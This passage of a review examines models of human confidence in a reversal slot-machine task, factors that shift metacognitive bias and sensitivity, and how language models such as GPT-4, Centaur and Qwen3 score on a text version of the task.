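The Forward model uses the parameters that best predict the students' choices, yet when it plays alone it chooses correctly on only 76 per cent of trials, compared with 86 per cent for the students. This gap can arise because fitting only requires the model to predict a student's next choice from the payoffs that the student has just received. When the model plays alone, its own choices determine which payoffs it learns from. If it leaves a good machine after an unlucky payoff, its estimate of that machine stays low until it happens to choose it again.

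For this reason, *Ten simple rules* recommends simulating every fitted model, and it gives an extreme example from a reversal task. A model that tends to repeat its last choice can predict a learner's choices better than one that stays after a win and switches after a loss. But its choices don't depend on payoffs, so it can never follow a reversal when it is simulated making its own choices.

The Forward model is not nearly that bad, but the gap of ten percentage points means that it lacks something the students used. The students knew that the machines always swap together, and roughly how often. Ershadmanesh and colleagues tried adding each kind of knowledge to the models.

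### Learning about the machine not chosen

The first improved model has one learning rate for payoffs that are better than expected and another for those that are worse. It also updates the machine that the student did not choose:

Q(other) = Q(other) + α(other) × prediction error

Here α(other) is usually negative. Suppose the estimates are 60 and 40, and the chosen machine pays 40, so the prediction error is −20. With a learning rate of 0.5 for bad surprises and an α(other) of −0.4, the chosen machine's estimate drops to 50 and the other's rises to 48. One more bad payoff would put the other machine's estimate above the chosen one's, although the other machine has not been tried.

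This model predicted choices much better than the simple one, but its performance rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The ratio's properties hardly changed. It remained unrelated to performance (a correlation of 0.01) and did not differ significantly between the two conditions. The Backward model's correlation with the QSR was 0.35, lower than before.

### Knowing how long a stretch lasts

The second improvement is a hidden semi-Markov model. Like the ideal observer, it is given the payoff distributions in advance and only has to infer which machine is currently better, so it keeps no running estimates of what the machines pay. But its chance of a swap depends on how long the current stretch has lasted, instead of staying at 1 in 20.

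The model needs a belief about how long stretches usually are. Ershadmanesh and colleagues describe that belief with a negative binomial distribution, in which the probability of a stretch of d trials is proportional to

C(d + n − 1, d) × pⁿ × (1 − p)ᵈ

for lengths up to 70. C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The values of n and p, fitted to each student, determine the average length and how regular the lengths are. If n is 1, the chance of a swap is the same on every trial, and larger values of n allow more regular stretches.

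Marković, Reiter and Kiebel (2019), in *Predicting change*, measured how much this knowledge helps by simulating players in a reversal task where the better option won 80 per cent of the time and reversals came about every 20 trials. When the intervals were fairly regular, a player who knew this was right on 87 per cent of trials, compared with 81 per cent for one who expected a reversal at any moment. The first player nearly ignored signs of a second reversal just after the first, and became very alert to them 20 to 30 trials later. When the intervals were irregular, the same habits made the first player the worst of the four compared.

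In the slot machine task, the block-length model chose correctly on 87 per cent of trials and the students on 86 per cent, which is not a significant difference. But the block-length model predicted the students' individual choices much worse than the simple learning model did.

Ershadmanesh and colleagues therefore mixed the two:

P(choice) = γ × P(simple learning) + (1 − γ) × P(block-length model)

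The weight γ, between 0 and 1, is also fitted. The next table compares all four models in the easier condition. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) measures how badly a model predicts the choices and adds a penalty for each extra parameter, so lower is better.

| Model | BIC | Performance when it plays alone |
|---|---|---|
| Simple learning | 232 | 0.76 |
| Separate learning rates | 199 | 0.79 |
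| Block length | 303 | 0.87 |
| Mixture | 213 | 0.85 |

Ershadmanesh and colleagues call the mixture the best account of the students' behaviour, but they compared it only with the simple and block-length models. Its lead over the simple model was not significant on BIC, though a more lenient criterion clearly favoured it. The model with separate learning rates has a lower BIC than the mixture, and its real lead may be larger. In that comparison the simple model has a BIC of 244, and the extra 12 points are exactly the penalty for two more parameters, so Ershadmanesh and colleagues seem to have counted L and H as well. The mixture has the advantage of performing almost as well as the students. This matters a good deal for the MetaRL.Ratio, because a Forward performance of 0.85 lowers the floor from 0.66 to 0.59.

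The mixture also described confidence better, reducing the average gap between the Backward model's ratings and the students' from about 0.75 to 0.68. The Backward mixture's estimates of how long students believed a stretch lasted differed from the true 20 trials by about eight on average, usually because they were too long, while the Forward mixture's were within one trial. So again, the students' confidence adapted more slowly than their choices. But the ratio still correlated at 0.49 with average confidence.

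It is unclear whether the mixture improved agreement with the QSR. Ershadmanesh and colleagues report a correlation of 0.69 in the main text, which would be a clear improvement on 0.50, but a caption in their supplement describes the same correlation, in the same condition, as not significant. With 54 students, a correlation of 0.69 would be significant, so either the reported value or the caption must be wrong.

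The block-length model may also be less useful where players don't know the schedule. Marković and colleagues fitted a similar model to 22 people who were told only that the chances of winning might change. About a quarter of them seemed to anticipate reversals. In *Revealing human sensitivity to a latent temporal structure of changes*, Marković, Reiter and Kiebel (2022) gave 74 people a much longer task with either regular or irregular reversals. Average performance did not differ reliably between the two groups, and people varied widely in what they seemed to believe about the timing. A model that assumes players know the schedule would describe some of these people well and others badly, so the ratio could reflect both the model's fit to a player and the player's insight.

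### What the model should count as confidence

In every version so far, the model's confidence is the probability of the chosen machine. Ershadmanesh and colleagues tried two other quantities with the simple learning model: the estimated value of the chosen machine, and the size of the gap between the two machines' estimated values, whichever machine the student picked. The gap matched the students' ratings best.

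This result complicates the use of the ratio. If confidence followed the gap alone, students would be just as sure when they picked the machine with the lower estimate as when they picked the other, and could not notice when they had chosen against their own estimates. Comay and colleagues found a similar excess of confidence in wrong choices. Ershadmanesh and colleagues kept the probability because it made the Backward model's performance respond most strongly to noise in the reports. That sensitivity suits a measure of insight, but it means the Backward model is not the best available description of how the students arrived at their ratings.

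### Allowing for confidence leak

The last remedy deals with the carry-over from one report to the next. A learning model without carry-over can imitate sluggish reports only by learning slowly, and a lower learning rate changes how well it plays. Students whose successive ratings resembled each other more did have lower Backward learning rates, with a correlation of −0.27 in the easier condition and −0.46 in the harder one. Some of what looks like poor insight in the ratio may therefore be a habit of reporting. The leaky Backward model gives that habit a term of its own:

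confidence = λ × current confidence + (1 − λ) × previous confidence

If λ is 1, nothing carries over. Adding the term to the simple learning model raised the average Backward learning rate from 0.66 to 0.71, still well below the Forward model's 0.94. This form of carry-over therefore explains only a small part of the difference between the two models.

The correlation between the ratio and average confidence fell from 0.40 to 0.19 and was no longer significant. Ershadmanesh and colleagues conclude that the ratio had become independent of average confidence, but with 54 students, this result is also compatible with a true correlation of 0.40. In the mixture model, the leaky term reduced the correlation only from 0.49 to 0.41.

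The article also defines the carry-over term in two ways. In the results section, the previous confidence is the rating the student gave, but in the methods equation it is the model's own previous value. Using the student's rating gives the model new information about the student on every trial, so the term can absorb any slow change in how the student uses the scale, including drift unrelated to the machines. Using the model's own value can only smooth its output. The two versions could produce different Backward models, and so different ratios, from the same reports.

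## What raises or lowers metacognitive accuracy in people

People's confidence reports can be too high or too low overall (metacognitive bias), or they can separate right choices from wrong ones poorly (low metacognitive sensitivity). Most of the influences that researchers have found affect bias. There is less evidence about sensitivity and efficiency, partly because both are harder to measure reliably. Only a few of the experiments used changing bandits. The rest used bandits with fixed odds, prediction games or judgements about images, so their results may not apply to changing bandits.

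### Harder payoffs

In Ershadmanesh and colleagues' slot machine study, more erratic payoffs lowered students' average confidence rating from 3.98 in the easier condition to 3.79 in the harder one, but did not significantly change their metacognitive efficiency, as measured by MetaRL.Ratio.

Participants' accuracy dropped by 8 percentage points. Their confidence dropped by about 5 points if the rating scale runs from 0 to 100 per cent, or about 2 if it runs from 50 to 100, so it fell 3 to 6 points less than accuracy. Psychologists have found this pattern in many other tasks and call it the hard–easy effect. When a task gets harder, people become less confident, but not by enough to match their drop in accuracy.

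The fitted models show something similar. The Forward model's inverse temperature fell from 15 to 10, which means that the students' choices became a good deal more random. The Backward model's fell only from 20.7 to 20.1. Ershadmanesh and colleagues suggest that the students knew their choices had become noisier and lowered their confidence to match. On these figures, they allowed for only a small part of the change. (Elsewhere the article gives the Backward model's average in the easier condition as 24.1, so the size of its drop is uncertain.)

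### Gains and losses

Lebreton and colleagues found in *Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning* that people are more confident when they play for gains than when they try to avoid losses, even if they choose equally well. In each of two experiments, 18 people learned by trial and error which symbol in a pair was better. Some pairs could bring gains and others losses, and the odds stayed fixed. For some pairs, people saw the outcomes of both symbols, and for others they saw only the outcome of the one they chose.

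| | Confidence with gains | Confidence with losses |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, own payoff only (scale 0 to 10) | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Experiment 1, both payoffs (scale 0 to 10) | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| Experiment 2, overall (scale 50 to 100%) | 85% | 77% |

Players in the second experiment reported probabilities and earned more by reporting honestly, so we can compare their confidence with their accuracy. When they saw only their own payoff, they were overconfident by 14 percentage points with gains and by less than 2 with losses. The threat of losses made their general level of confidence more accurate because it offset their existing overconfidence. Seeing both payoffs also reduced overconfidence with gains, to 2.5 points.

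Lebreton and colleagues attribute the gap to context value, a running estimate of how well a pair of symbols pays on average. A pair that usually brings gains has a high context value, which raises confidence in either choice. Independent evidence that people keep such an estimate comes from a test after the learning phase, in which players chose between symbols from different pairs. They preferred the better symbol from a losing pair, which had a 25 per cent chance of losing a euro, to the worse symbol from a winning pair, which had a 25 per cent chance of winning one. People seem to remember how a symbol compared with its partner, even when this leads them to choose the symbol that pays less.

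Salem-Garcia, Palminteri and Lebreton (2023), in *Linking confidence biases to reinforcement learning processes*, trace the bias back to how people learn. In their account, people learn more from payoffs that confirm their choice than from payoffs that contradict it, and they judge payoffs relative to the context. When they then rate their confidence, they give too much weight to the learned value of the option they chose. People with stronger learning biases also tended to have stronger confidence biases. Biased learning could explain the puzzle the paper starts from, that overconfidence and the gain–loss gap persist even though players see a payoff after every choice and could use it to correct themselves. However, the evidence is a correlation across people, so a third trait could cause both biases.

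The drop in confidence when people face losses is well established. *Robust valence-induced biases on motor response and confidence in human reinforcement learning* reports it in all six versions of the task, with 108 people altogether. People usually also respond more slowly when they face losses, and they might have taken this slowness as a sign of doubt, but the difference in confidence remained in one version where the difference in speed disappeared.

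These figures all measure bias in tasks with fixed odds. In a third experiment, Lebreton and colleagues reversed the odds within some pairs, and they report that people's flexibility then differed between gains and losses. The Leuven slot machines offered only gains. Subtracting 100 points from every payoff would turn the gains into losses without making the task harder, and the results with fixed odds suggest that average confidence would fall.

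### Control over what one sees

A bandit player chooses which machine to learn about next. In *Controllability boosts neural and cognitive signatures of changes-of-mind in uncertain environments*, Rouault and colleagues tested whether this control itself affects confidence. Their 33 participants watched short sequences of tilted bars drawn from an orange or a blue category. Each category had its own typical tilt, but the tilts overlapped enough to leave some doubt about which category the bars came from.

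In the condition without control, people reported which category the bars had come from, and that category changed at unpredictable moments. In the condition with control, they pressed one of two keys to produce bars from a target category, and the correct key changed at unpredictable moments. The researchers closely matched the bars and key presses across the two conditions. People rated their confidence as high or low.

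When people had control, they changed their response on 22 per cent of trials, compared with 32 per cent without it. They needed more contrary evidence before changing, and after a reversal they lost more confidence and took longer to adapt. When they did change, their confidence depended less on how strong the evidence was, but they were more likely to stay with the new response on the next trial, as if testing a hypothesis.

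The larger fall after reversals is a temporary change in the level of confidence. The weaker dependence on evidence might indicate lower sensitivity, but sensitivity is how well confidence separates right choices from wrong ones, which differs from how closely it follows the evidence. People were also slightly more accurate when they had control (82 against 78 per cent), so a fair comparison of insight would have to account for this difference.

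The conditions also differed in whether people looked back at bars they had seen or ahead to bars they would produce. Rouault and colleagues therefore ran a version in which people had no control and guessed either which category the computer had just used or which it would use next. Confidence fell by about the same amount after a reversal in both cases, so control is the more likely cause. An ordinary bandit task can't reveal the effect of control, because the player always has it. Measuring that effect would require a second group who judge which machine is better while watching a computer choose.

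### Differences that last

Some people are confident in almost everything they do. Ershadmanesh and colleagues tested which of a player's traits persist by correlating the students' results in the easier condition with their results in the harder one, which the students played on a different occasion.

| Measure | Correlation between the two conditions |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.70 |
| Performance of the Backward model | 0.39 |
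| MetaRL.Ratio | 0.35 |
| Students' own performance | 0.07 |

Students who gave higher confidence ratings than others in one condition usually did so in the other. The ratio was much less consistent, and with only 54 students, its true correlation between conditions could lie between about 0.09 and 0.56. Performance in one condition was almost uncorrelated with performance in the other. This surprised the researchers, and it is odd, since one would expect people who are good at a task to remain good at a slightly harder version of it.

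Average confidence might account for part of the ratio's consistency, because the two are correlated at 0.40. If nothing else about the ratio were stable, and this link were equally strong in both conditions, we would expect the ratio to correlate across conditions at about 0.40 × 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.11. The observed correlation of 0.35 is well above that, but the group is too small to rule out a true value of 0.11. Ershadmanesh and colleagues also take the ratio's unchanged average as a sign that it reflects a stable human characteristic. The correlation is a better test of this, because the average can stay the same even when individuals change rank.

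Even average confidence is less consistent over longer intervals. Loosen, Seow and Hauser (2024), in *Consistency within change*, had 219 people play a prediction game twice, nearly three months apart. Players place a bucket on the edge of a circle to catch a particle that flies out from the centre. The particles land near the same spot for a while, and then the spot jumps somewhere else. Before each launch, players rate their confidence that they will catch the particle. The consistency of their ratings was above 0.9 within a session, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only about 0.52 between sessions.

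Somatori and Kunisato, in *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence*, looked for a stable trait with a different measure. They assume that a person's report scatters around the true chance of being right, shifted by a constant bias:

confidence = 100 × P(correct) + bias + random error

A person's confidence is more precise when the random error is smaller, and the study defines metacognitive ability as this precision. Seventy-eight students answered general knowledge questions and took a picture memory test. Precision was unrelated to how well they did on either task, and students who were precise on one tended to be precise on the other. A second experiment, with a reversal task, showed the same pattern more weakly.

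Precision in this sense differs from sensitivity. In the settled part of a stretch, a good player's chance of being right hardly varies, so someone who reports the same high confidence every time will be very precise without identifying any mistakes. The trait that persists across these tasks may therefore be how consistently people use the confidence scale as much as insight.

### Mood

*Mood and implicit confidence independently fluctuate at different time scales* (da Fonseca, Maffei and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people trust their judgement more when they are in a good mood. Two groups, of 27 and 23 people, took part twice a day for ten days. At each session they rated their mood and then judged images, either which of two circles held more dots or which way a blurred pattern tilted.

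The researchers let people skip some trials instead of asking how confident they were. A right answer earned 3 points, a wrong one nothing, and a skip 2 points. To earn the most points, people should skip whenever they are less than two-thirds sure, so a person who skips often probably has low confidence. In a second stage, a skip brought an 80 per cent chance of 3 points, which raised the threshold for skipping to 80 per cent.

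People's moods rose and fell within a day or half a day, whereas their confidence drifted over about two and a half days, and the two did not consistently move together. This is evidence against a close link between everyday mood and bias in perception, at least among healthy young adults, most of them students. The results provide little evidence about strong emotions, which few participants can have felt on ten ordinary days.

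Lavín, García and Fuentes (2024), in *Navigating Uncertainty*, reach the opposite conclusion from a learning task with one reversal. They report that low mood reduced the confidence of their 22 players and made them explore more. But they never asked anyone about mood. They calculated it from each player's payoffs, as a running average of prediction errors:

mood(new) = mood(old) + η(reward − Q − mood(old))

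Here η sets how quickly the average changes. "Mood" in this sense falls whenever payoffs disappoint. An ideal observer with no moods would also lose confidence after disappointing payoffs, because they suggest that the odds have changed. The finding may therefore reflect ordinary learning rather than mood. A better test would change people's mood with something unrelated to the payoffs, such as music, just before a reversal task.

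### Compulsivity, anxiety and depression

People with obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) have unwanted thoughts and repeat actions such as washing or checking, often while recognising that the actions are excessive. Psychologists have long suspected that something is wrong with these people's confidence or how they use it. In *Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence*, Vaghi, Luyckx and colleagues (2017) used the bucket game to test this in 24 patients and 25 people without OCD. The game is a changing learning task but not a bandit, because wherever players put the bucket, they see where the particle lands and so don't need to explore.

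After each throw, the patients moved the bucket by an average of 52 per cent of the distance between it and the particle, compared with 31 per cent in the other group. They followed the latest particle instead of averaging over several. Yet their confidence fell after a jump and then recovered, just as it did in the other group. People normally move the bucket more when their confidence changes more. This link was less than half as strong in the patients, and weakest in those with the most severe symptoms. Vaghi and colleagues conclude that patients know how settled the situation is but fail to act on that knowledge.

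*Transdiagnostic Phenotyping Reveals a Host of Metacognitive Deficits Implicated in Compulsivity* (Seow and Gillan, 2020) reports a study in which 437 people from the general population played an online version of the game and completed nine questionnaires about symptoms. The link between confidence and action was again weaker in people with more OCD symptoms, and also in those with high scores for depression, impulsivity, alcohol problems and several other conditions. The researchers then regrouped the answers into three broad dimensions: compulsive behaviour and intrusive thought, anxious-depression, and social withdrawal. Only compulsivity was associated with a weaker link, by about 18 per cent for each standard deviation increase in compulsivity.

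This time the weaker link came from people's confidence. Compulsive people moved the bucket normally, but their confidence was too high and responded less to surprises, to uncertainty and to whether they had caught the last particle. Confidence was 6.7 points higher on a 100-point scale for each standard deviation of compulsivity, and 3.4 points lower for each standard deviation of anxious-depression. If both effects are real, they would partly cancel in the many OCD patients who are also anxious or depressed. Seow and Gillan suggest that this is why Vaghi and colleagues saw normal confidence in their patients.

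Loosen and colleagues then tried to repeat these findings in their own sample and found none of them.

| | Vaghi and colleagues | Seow and Gillan | Loosen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24 patients, 25 controls | 437 from the general population | 219 from the general population |
| What they compared | diagnosis of OCD | compulsivity dimension | OCD symptom score |
| Average confidence | no difference | higher | no relationship |
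| Bucket movements | larger | no relationship | no relationship |
| Link between confidence and action | weaker | weaker | no relationship |

Loosen and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a correlation of 0.27 between OCD symptoms and confidence, as in Seow and Gillan's data. They found −0.03, and with 219 people the true value is unlikely to be above about 0.11. They did not compute the compulsivity dimension, so its effect could still be real. But Seow and Gillan also found the weaker link with the plain OCD questionnaire, and that result did not replicate. The strength of the link also changed a lot within the same person over three months, with a reliability of 0.43, which makes it a poor marker of a lasting trait.

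A later study of when people set themselves reminders, *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting*, also found no weakened link between confidence and action in compulsive people, and it cites two more failures to find one in small groups of patients. Its own sample may have been too small to detect such a subtle effect. The idea that compulsive people fail to act on their confidence has little support beyond the two original experiments.

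Perception experiments separate bias from sensitivity more clearly. *Differences in metacognitive functioning between obsessive–compulsive disorder patients and highly compulsive individuals* (Hoven, Rouault and colleagues, 2023) compared 40 unmedicated OCD patients, 40 healthy people, and 40 people from the general population whose OCD symptom scores matched the patients'. Everyone judged which of two boxes held more dots and rated the chance that they were right.

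The patients with OCD were as accurate as the healthy group but less confident, by about 8.5 percentage points after adjusting for anxiety and depression. Because the healthy group was overconfident, the patients' lower confidence matched their accuracy better. The patients' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones as well as the healthy group's did, so the groups differed in metacognitive bias but not in sensitivity.

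The highly compulsive people without a diagnosis were as confident as the patients but made more mistakes, so they were overconfident. Their confidence also differed less between right and wrong answers. Hoven and colleagues correctly read this second result as poorer sensitivity, but it need not mean poorer efficiency, since these people were also less accurate. Carelessness is another possible explanation. Someone who clicks at random can score high on a symptom questionnaire, and will make many mistakes with misplaced confidence in the dot task. The researchers removed people who failed attention checks, but some careless people pass them.

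*Metacognitive impairments extend perceptual decision making weaknesses in compulsivity* offers better evidence of a loss of efficiency, because it found one in highly compulsive people, also from the general population, that went beyond their weaker perceptual decisions. Together, the perception results suggest lower confidence in patients and possibly poorer insight in highly compulsive people without a diagnosis, so researchers can't safely use the second group as a stand-in for the first. "Compulsive" disorders also differ from one another. Hoven, de Boer and colleagues (2022) note in *Metacognition and the effect of incentive motivation in two compulsive disorders* that earlier research had found underconfidence in OCD but overconfidence in gambling disorder.

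In *Individuals with anxiety and depression use atypical decision strategies*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reanalysed a reversal task in which 32 patients with anxiety or depression chose the right option less often than 54 healthy people. They did not study confidence, but in a reversal bandit study that did, a measure of metacognitive sensitivity not corrected for task performance would probably make such patients look less insightful.

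The patients also seemed to choose differently. On each trial, the screen showed how much each option would pay if it paid at all. Fang and colleagues estimated that patients gave 36 per cent of the weight to this amount alone, regardless of how likely the option was to pay, compared with 14 per cent in the healthy group. Once the model allowed for such habits, the two groups no longer differed in learning rate. The MetaRL.Ratio could therefore differ between the groups merely because its learning model describes patients' choices less accurately than healthy people's.

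### Noise in the report

Even people with no bias and no symptoms lose information between making a choice and reporting their confidence in it. In *Sources of Metacognitive Inefficiency*, a review of perception research, Medha Shekhar and Dobromir Rahnev (2021) classify these losses by whether they are systematic or random, and by whether they affect the information that confidence is based on or arise as the person turns that information into a judgement. Confidence leak, for example, is systematic. Pure random noise is the simplest kind of loss, and its effect is easy to calculate.

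Suppose a player's confidence reports average 0.8 after right choices and 0.6 after wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each case. Then suppose random noise is added to every report.

| Standard deviation of the added noise | Area under the type-2 ROC curve |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 |

Average confidence and performance stay the same throughout, so noise lowers sensitivity and efficiency without changing bias. Gains, losses and difficulty seem to change bias but not sensitivity or efficiency.

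Ershadmanesh and colleagues attribute their students' low learning rate in the Backward model mainly to the similarity between successive confidence reports. But in their simulations, adding noise to the players' reports also lowered the model's learning rate and inverse temperature. A student whose confidence tracked the payoffs but who used the slider carelessly might therefore also have a low Backward learning rate.

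### Training

If noise and bad habits limit people's insight, practice with feedback might improve it. Carpenter and colleagues tested this over eight sessions of a perception task. One group of 29 people received feedback on their confidence judgements, scored so that accurate confidence earned more, and a control group of 32 received feedback only on their decisions. The first group's Brier scores improved relative to the control group's, and the improvement extended to a memory task that neither group had practised.

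Carpenter and colleagues showed that a shift in bias alone can improve a Brier score by artificially raising real confidence ratings. Their trained group became more confident, but its M-ratio also rose, and people whose confidence shifted early tended to gain more efficiency later. The researchers concluded that training had changed both bias and efficiency.

Rouy and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive improvement*, doubted that the training had improved people's insight into their own choices. They noted that the original experiment paid no reward in its first session, so people may have tried harder on their confidence ratings once money was at stake. The instructions for the confidence scale also didn't match how ratings earned points, so people may have been learning the scoring system. Rouy and colleagues repeated the training with rewards in every session and consistent instructions,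 and found moderate evidence that it did not improve insight. The evidence that feedback can shift people's general level of confidence is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it can make them better judges of their own choices.

Both experiments trained people on images. Seow and Gillan suggest trying such training with compulsive patients, but a version for changing bandits would need a different design. In the reversal task, immediate feedback on confidence would reveal which machine is better, so a trainer would have to wait until the machines had swapped and then give one score for the whole period before the swap.

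## How language models have done on the task

Coda-Forno and colleagues first adapted the slot machine task of Ershadmanesh and colleagues for language models in 2024, rewriting it as text for the benchmark CogBench. They tested 35 models, the best known being OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2. All of these are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have used CogBench to test newer models.

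### The casino prompt

The prompt describes a casino with two slot machines, J and F, one of which always pays more on average. It states that the better machine changes every 18 to 22 trials without warning and that payoffs lie between 20 and 80 dollars. The machines average 60 and 40, as in the easier condition in Leuven. Each game has about 80 trials, divided into four stretches by three changes, compared with the students' 400 trials. The games are shorter because some of the models could take in only a short text.

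Each prompt repeats the instructions and lists all the earlier trials, one per line, with the machine chosen, the confidence reported and the payoff. This list is the model's only record of the game. The question of which machine to choose follows the list, with a reminder that good results require exploring both. In reply to a second question, the model then rates its confidence that its choice was the best, on a scale from 0 ("this was a guess") to 1 ("very certain"). The program then adds the trial to the list.

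The models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. Coda-Forno and colleagues tried two prompts that ask for reasoning first, and both helped, but they tried them only on five models and in two other experiments. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero, so a model always gave its most probable answer. Each model played ten games, which could differ only in the payoffs and the timing of the swaps.

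### How the scores compare with people's

Each model gets a performance score and a metacognition score, which is the QSR of its stretched confidence reports. Coda-Forno and colleagues put both scores on a scale where a random player gets 0 and the average person gets 1:

normalised score = (model − random player) / (average person − random player)

For example, if a random player is right on 50 per cent of trials and people are right on 86 per cent, a model that is right on 68 per cent scores 0.5.

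A model with a negative performance score picks the worse machine more often than chance, but a negative metacognition score is much easier to get. A player who chooses at random and reports random confidence between 0 and 1 has an average QSR of 0.67. A model that also chooses at random but is nearly certain almost every time has a QSR of about 0.50. If people averaged 0.80, that model's normalised score would be about −1.25, even though it was no more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

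Coda-Forno and colleagues discuss seven well-known models in detail, and most of them had trouble finding the better machine. The exceptions were GPT-4 and Claude 1, which both reached human level in five of the six experiments that have a performance score. No model reached human level in the sixth, a game about inflating balloons without bursting them, so the bandit task must be among the five.

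Human level is a modest standard in this task. The simple stay-or-switch rule, which uses only the last payoff, is right on about 85 per cent of trials, much like the students. The lower-scoring models could therefore have reached human level by using only the last line of the list.

The models' results in other experiments suggest why they failed on the changing bandit. In the horizon task, where the machines never change, most models earned more than people while hardly exploring. Sticking with whichever machine looks best works well there but fails after a swap. In another bandit experiment, almost all the models learned much more from good surprises than from bad ones, a habit that would make a player slow to leave a machine that has stopped paying. Coda-Forno and colleagues did not test whether either habit caused the failures.

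The models that chose well also showed some metacognition, though less than people. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that metacognition emerges in high-performing models, but the QSR can't establish this because it partly measures performance.

### The effect of human feedback

Coda-Forno and colleagues ran a regression on all 35 models to predict the metacognition score from features of each model, such as its size and how it was trained. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers, scored higher (β = 0.461 ± 0.15, z = 5.9). The z value matches the other two numbers only if 0.15 is the margin of a 95 per cent interval rather than a standard error, so the interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.61.

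The effect is statistically clear, but it comes from a narrow set of models. Twenty-four of the 35 were versions of Meta's LLaMA 2. The paper lists only nine as trained with human feedback, and six of those were LLaMA 2 models. (The two Claude models were trained with an AI model's feedback instead.) The regression accounts for some models being versions of others, but the 35 still provide less information than 35 unrelated models would.

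The regression did not include performance as a feature, so feedback training may have made the models' reports more informative, or it may have improved their choices and so raised the QSR indirectly. Distinguishing these explanations would require a measure of metacognition that corrects for performance, or at least a comparison of models that choose equally well.

### A model trained on human choices

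In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a newer model, Llama 3.1 70B, to predict what people do in psychology experiments. Their training data, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, written out as text. They left the model's original parameters unchanged and trained only new ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the total.

On CogBench, Centaur performed better than the original Llama in every experiment and came closer to people on all ten behavioural measures, including metacognition. Binz and colleagues present these results in charts and don't discuss the bandit task separately.

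Some of the improvement may come from practice on similar games, because Psych-101 includes a changing bandit and a drifting four-armed one. Binz and colleagues report how well different models predicted the choices of people whose data they had held back from training. Converted from their log-likelihoods, the typical probability that each model gave to the choice a person actually made was:

| Experiment | Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Simple learning model |
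|---|---|---|---|
| Changing bandit | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Drifting four-armed bandit | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The learning model was at a disadvantage because it had to use the same parameters for everyone, while the language models could adapt to each person's earlier choices. Still, Centaur clearly learned something about how people play these games.

Predicting people's choices is a different skill from making good ones. *Reflection-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur on a different set of psychological tasks, two of which involve reversals, and found no overall improvement over the original model. Similarly, a model could come closer to people's metacognition scores by imitating when people tend to sound confident, without getting better at judging its own choices.

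### Thinking before choosing

Newer models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *NeuReasoner* (Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps, using Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Qwen3 is a family of open models from Alibaba that can run with this reasoning turned on or off.

In a third condition, thinking mode was off and the model worked inside NeuReasoner, a program that makes it reason in small steps. At each step, the model picks two roles from a fixed list, such as tracking a problem's constraints or checking a proposed answer. It then carries out each role in a separate request, reads both results and decides whether to continue or answer. Each choice in the bandit task took an average of 23 requests with the smallest model and 39 with the largest.

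Each model played five games in each condition, again at temperature zero. The table gives the normalised scores, with standard errors where the paper reports them.

| Model | Condition | Performance | Metacognition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Thinking off | 0.15 ± 0.13 | −1.86 |
| | Thinking on | 0.61 ± 0.20 | 0.32 |
| | NeuReasoner | 0.85 ± 0.18 | −0.24 |
| Qwen3 14B | Thinking off | 0.37 ± 0.10 | −1.96 |
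| | Thinking on | 1.36 ± 0.07 | 1.35 |
| | NeuReasoner | 0.91 ± 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | Thinking off | 0.38 ± 0.16 | −2.63 |
| | Thinking on | 1.18 ± 0.07 | 1.35 |
| | NeuReasoner | 0.86 ± 0.06 | 0.64 |

With thinking off, the Qwen3 models performed much like the weaker models of 2024. With thinking on, the two larger ones chose better than the average person and had higher metacognition scores. So Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that models show less metacognition than people no longer holds in general, at least by this measure.

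The 14B model's score of 1.36 also helps show what human accuracy the scale uses as its reference. If the reference were 86 per cent, the students' figure for the easier condition, the model would have been right on 99 per cent of trials. That is less than one mistake per game, but each game has three unannounced swaps, and even a perfect reasoner would usually need a bad payoff to notice each one. The reference was therefore probably lower. If it was 82 per cent, the average of the students' two conditions, the model was right on about 93 per cent of trials. With either reference, the three models with thinking off were right on only 55 to 64 per cent, far below the 85 per cent of the stay-or-switch rule.

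NeuReasoner improved the choices of all three models, but the two larger ones still chose better in thinking mode. The 8B model chose better with NeuReasoner than in thinking mode, although with five games the difference could easily be chance. Javadov and colleagues conclude that making decisions under uncertainty is among the skills that prompting alone can't fully bring out in a model that hasn't been trained to reason.

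Two comparisons tested whether the benefit came simply from using more computing power. In one, the model answered the same question as many times as NeuReasoner would have called it, and the majority answer counted. In the other, it reconsidered its previous answer that many times. Neither method performed nearly as well as NeuReasoner on the bandit task.

| Method | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
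| One answer | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Majority of many answers | −0.01 | 0.31 |
| Repeated reconsideration | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| NeuReasoner | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The metacognition scores are less trustworthy than the performance scores. The paper reports them without standard errors, and gives different values in another table. In that table, the 8B model with NeuReasoner scores 0.11 instead of −0.24, so it is unclear whether it did better or worse than a random player. The 8B and 32B models with thinking off also have the same score there, −1.898, although they made different choices. In both tables, the models scored very low with thinking off and much higher with NeuReasoner, but only the first table includes thinking mode.

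Better choices must again explain part of the improvement in these scores, but they can't explain all of it, because with thinking off, the 32B model chose better than the 8B model but had a lower metacognition score in the first table. One possible reason is the stretching, which can turn small differences between reports into extreme ones.

This appears to be the only published run of the task on models released in 2025 or 2026. There seems to be no published run on any OpenAI model after GPT-4 or any Anthropic model after Claude 2. The evidence on newer models comes from other bandit experiments, which recorded their choices but not their confidence.

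### Slow to leave an option that has stopped paying

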